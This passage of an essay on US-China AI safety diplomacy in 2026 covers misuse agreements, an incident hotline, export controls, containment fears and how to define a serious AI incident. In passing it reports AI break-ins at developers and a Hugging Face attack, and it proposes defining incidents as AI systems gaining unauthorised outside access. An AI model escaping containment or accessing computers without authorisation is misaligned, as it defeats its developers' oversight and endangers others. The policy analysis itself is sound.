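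Agreement becomes much harder when misuse policy covers open-weight models. A serious attempt to keep models from non-state actors would have to restrict the release of model weights, and nearly all Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to push for such restrictions, because China would see them as a disguised attempt to make its companies less competitive. That leaves easier measures, such as Xiao's proposals for a list of critical infrastructure that both sides would protect and a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. These measures are useful, but they do little to limit who can obtain models.

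Between May and September 2026, the US and Chinese governments went from announcing a dialogue to agreeing on an incident channel without publishing a misuse agreement in between, so events did not follow the order in the theory. During those months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock of these incidents made leaders more willing to engage on loss of control. The timing is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. The talks do show that governments can discuss accidents without settling misuse first.

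Regular contact, the second link, has been hard to maintain. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no official successor for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the choice of delegates. The Americans sent technical specialists and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into trade and politics. Xiao describes a related problem inside each country, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the authority.

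The present dialogue grew out of the trade talks. Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their governments, so nobody had to create a new forum. But they are not AI specialists, and a trade dispute can push AI aside. When they held a video call on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention AI, although the next AI session was due within weeks.

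Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the Commerce Department announced its new controls on rented computing power three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The summit still went ahead, and the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, so export controls do not make talks impossible. But the new controls may have made it harder for technical experts to get anything done.

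Even steady contact might not lead to rules. Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts have met in an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua. They have developed a common vocabulary and a list of proposals, some of which resemble what officials later adopted, but in seven years the dialogue has not led to a limit on either country's AI.

The Cold War is a more encouraging precedent for the third link, in which contacts lead to wider rules. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers opened a direct line between Moscow and Washington in August 1963, which is why people now call the AI channel a "red telephone". Nine years later, they agreed to limit missile defences. Better communication may have helped, but so did satellites that let each side count the other's missiles and a growing belief that neither could win a nuclear war. Waiting nine years for wider rules would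 also be far too slow for AI.

The third link is the weakest because it requires both governments to make a sacrifice that the earlier steps do not. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this leaves some room for hope, since Chinese cooperation could remove the stated reason. But Bessent might equally find another, and his remark in November about dangerous Chinese models suggests one. If American officials believe that criminals attack with Chinese AI, they can conclude that the United States must race to stay ahead. The misuse agenda would then work against the limits it was supposed to prepare the way for.

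Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, doubts that measures against misuse will work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other. If he is right, an agreement on misuse would work only if those powers already showed some of the restraint it was meant to produce.

### Honesty about the purpose

Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about bioterrorism but really fear an AI takeover. If so, anyone who notices has less reason to believe the rest of what they say, which is relevant to these talks too.

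That loss of credibility could damage a negotiation. Suppose American officials spent a year talking about terrorists and then asked China to cap its largest training runs. Terrorists do not train frontier models, so Chinese officials would reasonably wonder what the cap was for. They might decide that the Americans had always wanted to slow China down, and might then distrust the earlier measures too.

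The charge fits some advocates better than it fits the US Treasury. By May, Bessent's department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that hackers with powerful AI could exploit, so its concern about misuse was clearly genuine. A government can also worry about both dangers. It can avoid the charge by saying so from the start and explaining which danger each measure addresses.

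Toner recommends a similar openness towards China. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that a powerful way to influence China is "to honestly show what we're observing", and that the Hugging Face attack is the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center therefore wanted American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions. The briefing would embarrass an American company, but that would also make it persuasive, because governments seldom invent stories that embarrass their own industry.

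### Chinese fears of containment

Around the start of September, CCTV published a commentary that many observers read as China's conditions for the talks. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV said that negotiators should distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition, and that if the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they bind its own companies equally. CCTV also asked why China should restrict its models while companies like Anthropic escaped investigation and independent audits.

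The suspicion has some basis. Bessent spoke in May of spreading American values through the protocol, and later raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry replied with accusations of double standards. In the Brookings collection, Qi argues more gently that measures focused on restriction or containment could hold back legitimate innovation, widen the technology gap between countries and keep poorer ones out. He wants the measures to target clearly defined dangerous uses.

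The Center for American Progress answers that the United States already meets much of the second condition through its restrictions on American models, the Illinois audit law and investigations of OpenAI by several state attorneys general. But Beijing cannot check the most important part of this while the American framework for testing models stays secret. Publishing the framework would be an easy way to answer the complaint.

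China's second principle could help to widen an agreement, because a rule that applied equally to American and Chinese developers would have to cover how those developers behave. China may have raised the principle mainly for rhetorical advantage. Equal rules could also be weak, and the commentary called for disclosure and audits but not for slower development. Even so, audits of American companies in exchange for audits of Chinese ones would do more to address the risk of a developer accident than anything agreed so far.

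### Whether a narrow deal would use up the political will

Leaders have limited time for AI, and an agreement on terrorists' use of it would let them announce a success and move on. Bessent listed the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, although no published text contains it. If a sentence about human involvement is enough to make a summit a success, a president has little reason to spend months negotiating inspections and training limits.

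The record after the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is consistent with this worry. Biden and Xi issued it in November 2024, and no official AI talks followed for almost two years. But a new American president took office during that time, which would have interrupted the talks anyway. The record of 2026 suggests the opposite, since the agenda grew between May and September instead of shrinking after the first announcement.

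American domestic politics is another reason for caution. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that a channel with China would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Senator Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to the idea but wanted details, and Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported it. With senators this divided, one early scandal could end the talks. A modest success, such as a joint operation against a criminal group, might make senators more willing to support the next step. The effect of a narrow deal therefore depends heavily on whether its text also commits the governments to a date and a subject for that next step.

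### How much to put on the agenda now

Some American experts want to discuss loss of control immediately, without waiting for talks on misuse to lead there. In April, three of them travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to make that case. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the trip. Steven Kelly of the institute presented a method from intelligence work, in which analysts agree in advance on the warning signs of a crisis and then watch for them. Karson Elmgren explained ways of monitoring AI systems that have become too complex for people to supervise alone. The three came away convinced that there was a basis for official talks. Their evidence is a week of conversations, many of them private, but the September agreement on AI incidents supports their judgement.

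MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides only to exchange best practices, without bargaining. Technical experts from each side would describe how they test models and reduce particular risks, and each side would decide for itself which practices were useful enough to adopt. They take this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They cite the 2024 statement as a model because neither president made his commitment to human control of nuclear weapons conditional on the other's. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

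The two groups disagree less about which subjects to discuss than this suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander reject negotiation, but the exchange they propose would include alignment and techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment, and each side might promise to call the other when something urgent happened. Although their short list of risks covers hacking, weapons and unreliable systems, the methods they want to share are largely the ones a developer would need against an escaping model.

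Whether a government needs to negotiate depends on what a safety measure costs it in the race. Let *b* be the benefit of the measure to the country that adopts it, *c* its direct cost, and *l* the loss from falling behind a rival that does not adopt it. A government will act alone if

$$b > c + l$$

If the rival adopts the measure at the same time, *l* mostly disappears, and *b* only needs to exceed *c*. For example, two measures might each have a benefit of 10 and a direct cost of 3, in any unit. Isolating test machines from the internet barely slows a developer, so *l* might be 1, and a government would require it without any agreement. Halting automated AI research might have an *l* of 20, and a government would refuse to do it alone even though both countries would gain by acting together.

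Parallel action is therefore better suited to preventing a developer accident than to slowing a race between signatories. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange could spread better containment quickly, without waiting for trust or inspectors, but it cannot produce restraint where each side holds back only if the other does. Kelly and his co-authors are right that loss of control belongs on the agenda now, but putting it there will not slow a race unless someone eventually offers to hold back if the other side does.

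Before the September session, the Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes, asking for more than an exchange but less than a treaty. The two governments have since delivered one of the five in full.

| Proposal | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A direct line for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in September |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI | None published |
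| A working group on pacing development, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with a date, but no announced group on pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None published |
| A joint presidential statement on misalignment and loss of control | None; Xi spoke separately about human control |

Both the line and the dialogue let officials talk without committing either country to further action. Among the other four proposals, the one on alignment research would require the least sacrifice. The Center argues that a country that keeps a better method of control to itself only raises the chance that somebody else builds an uncontrollable model, so the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not. This holds for methods that only make models safer, but some research on control also makes models more useful, and companies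 would be slower to publish it.

### Defining a serious incident

The definition of a serious incident may decide whether the talks stay limited to misuse. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, *Yuyuan Tantian*, a CCTV social media account that often reflects official thinking, said it hoped the two sides would use the November session to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. It also wanted them to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a party that fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that they planned to take up specific problems in November.

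This is more demanding than anything American officials have described, and it concerns the signatories' own models. A government could report a model's escape on time only if its companies were required to tell it first, so both countries would need domestic reporting rules. A penalty for failing to report would give each government a reason to enforce them. The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could begin before the federal government was ready. Many of the leading American developers are in California, so the state could require them to report, although it cannot make commitments to China on behalf of the United States.

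A narrow definition would be easier to agree on. The two governments could start with any case in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to computers outside the organisation that runs it. Investigators can usually establish whether that has happened without deciding what the model intended. The definition would cover both the summer's break-ins and those by an agent that a criminal had released, so officials could call their counterparts before knowing who was to blame. This would help in the first hours, when, as Xiao warns, a government could easily mistake a technical failure for an attack.

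Reports of this kind come after the harm has started. Abiri therefore argues in Caixin that the talks should next cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a partial step, but it would bind developers only if both governments required their companies to pass the tests. A shared release standard would be the first result of these talks to require anything of developers before harm occurs. It would still not apply to models that companies keep for their own research, unless the negotiators counted internal use as a release.
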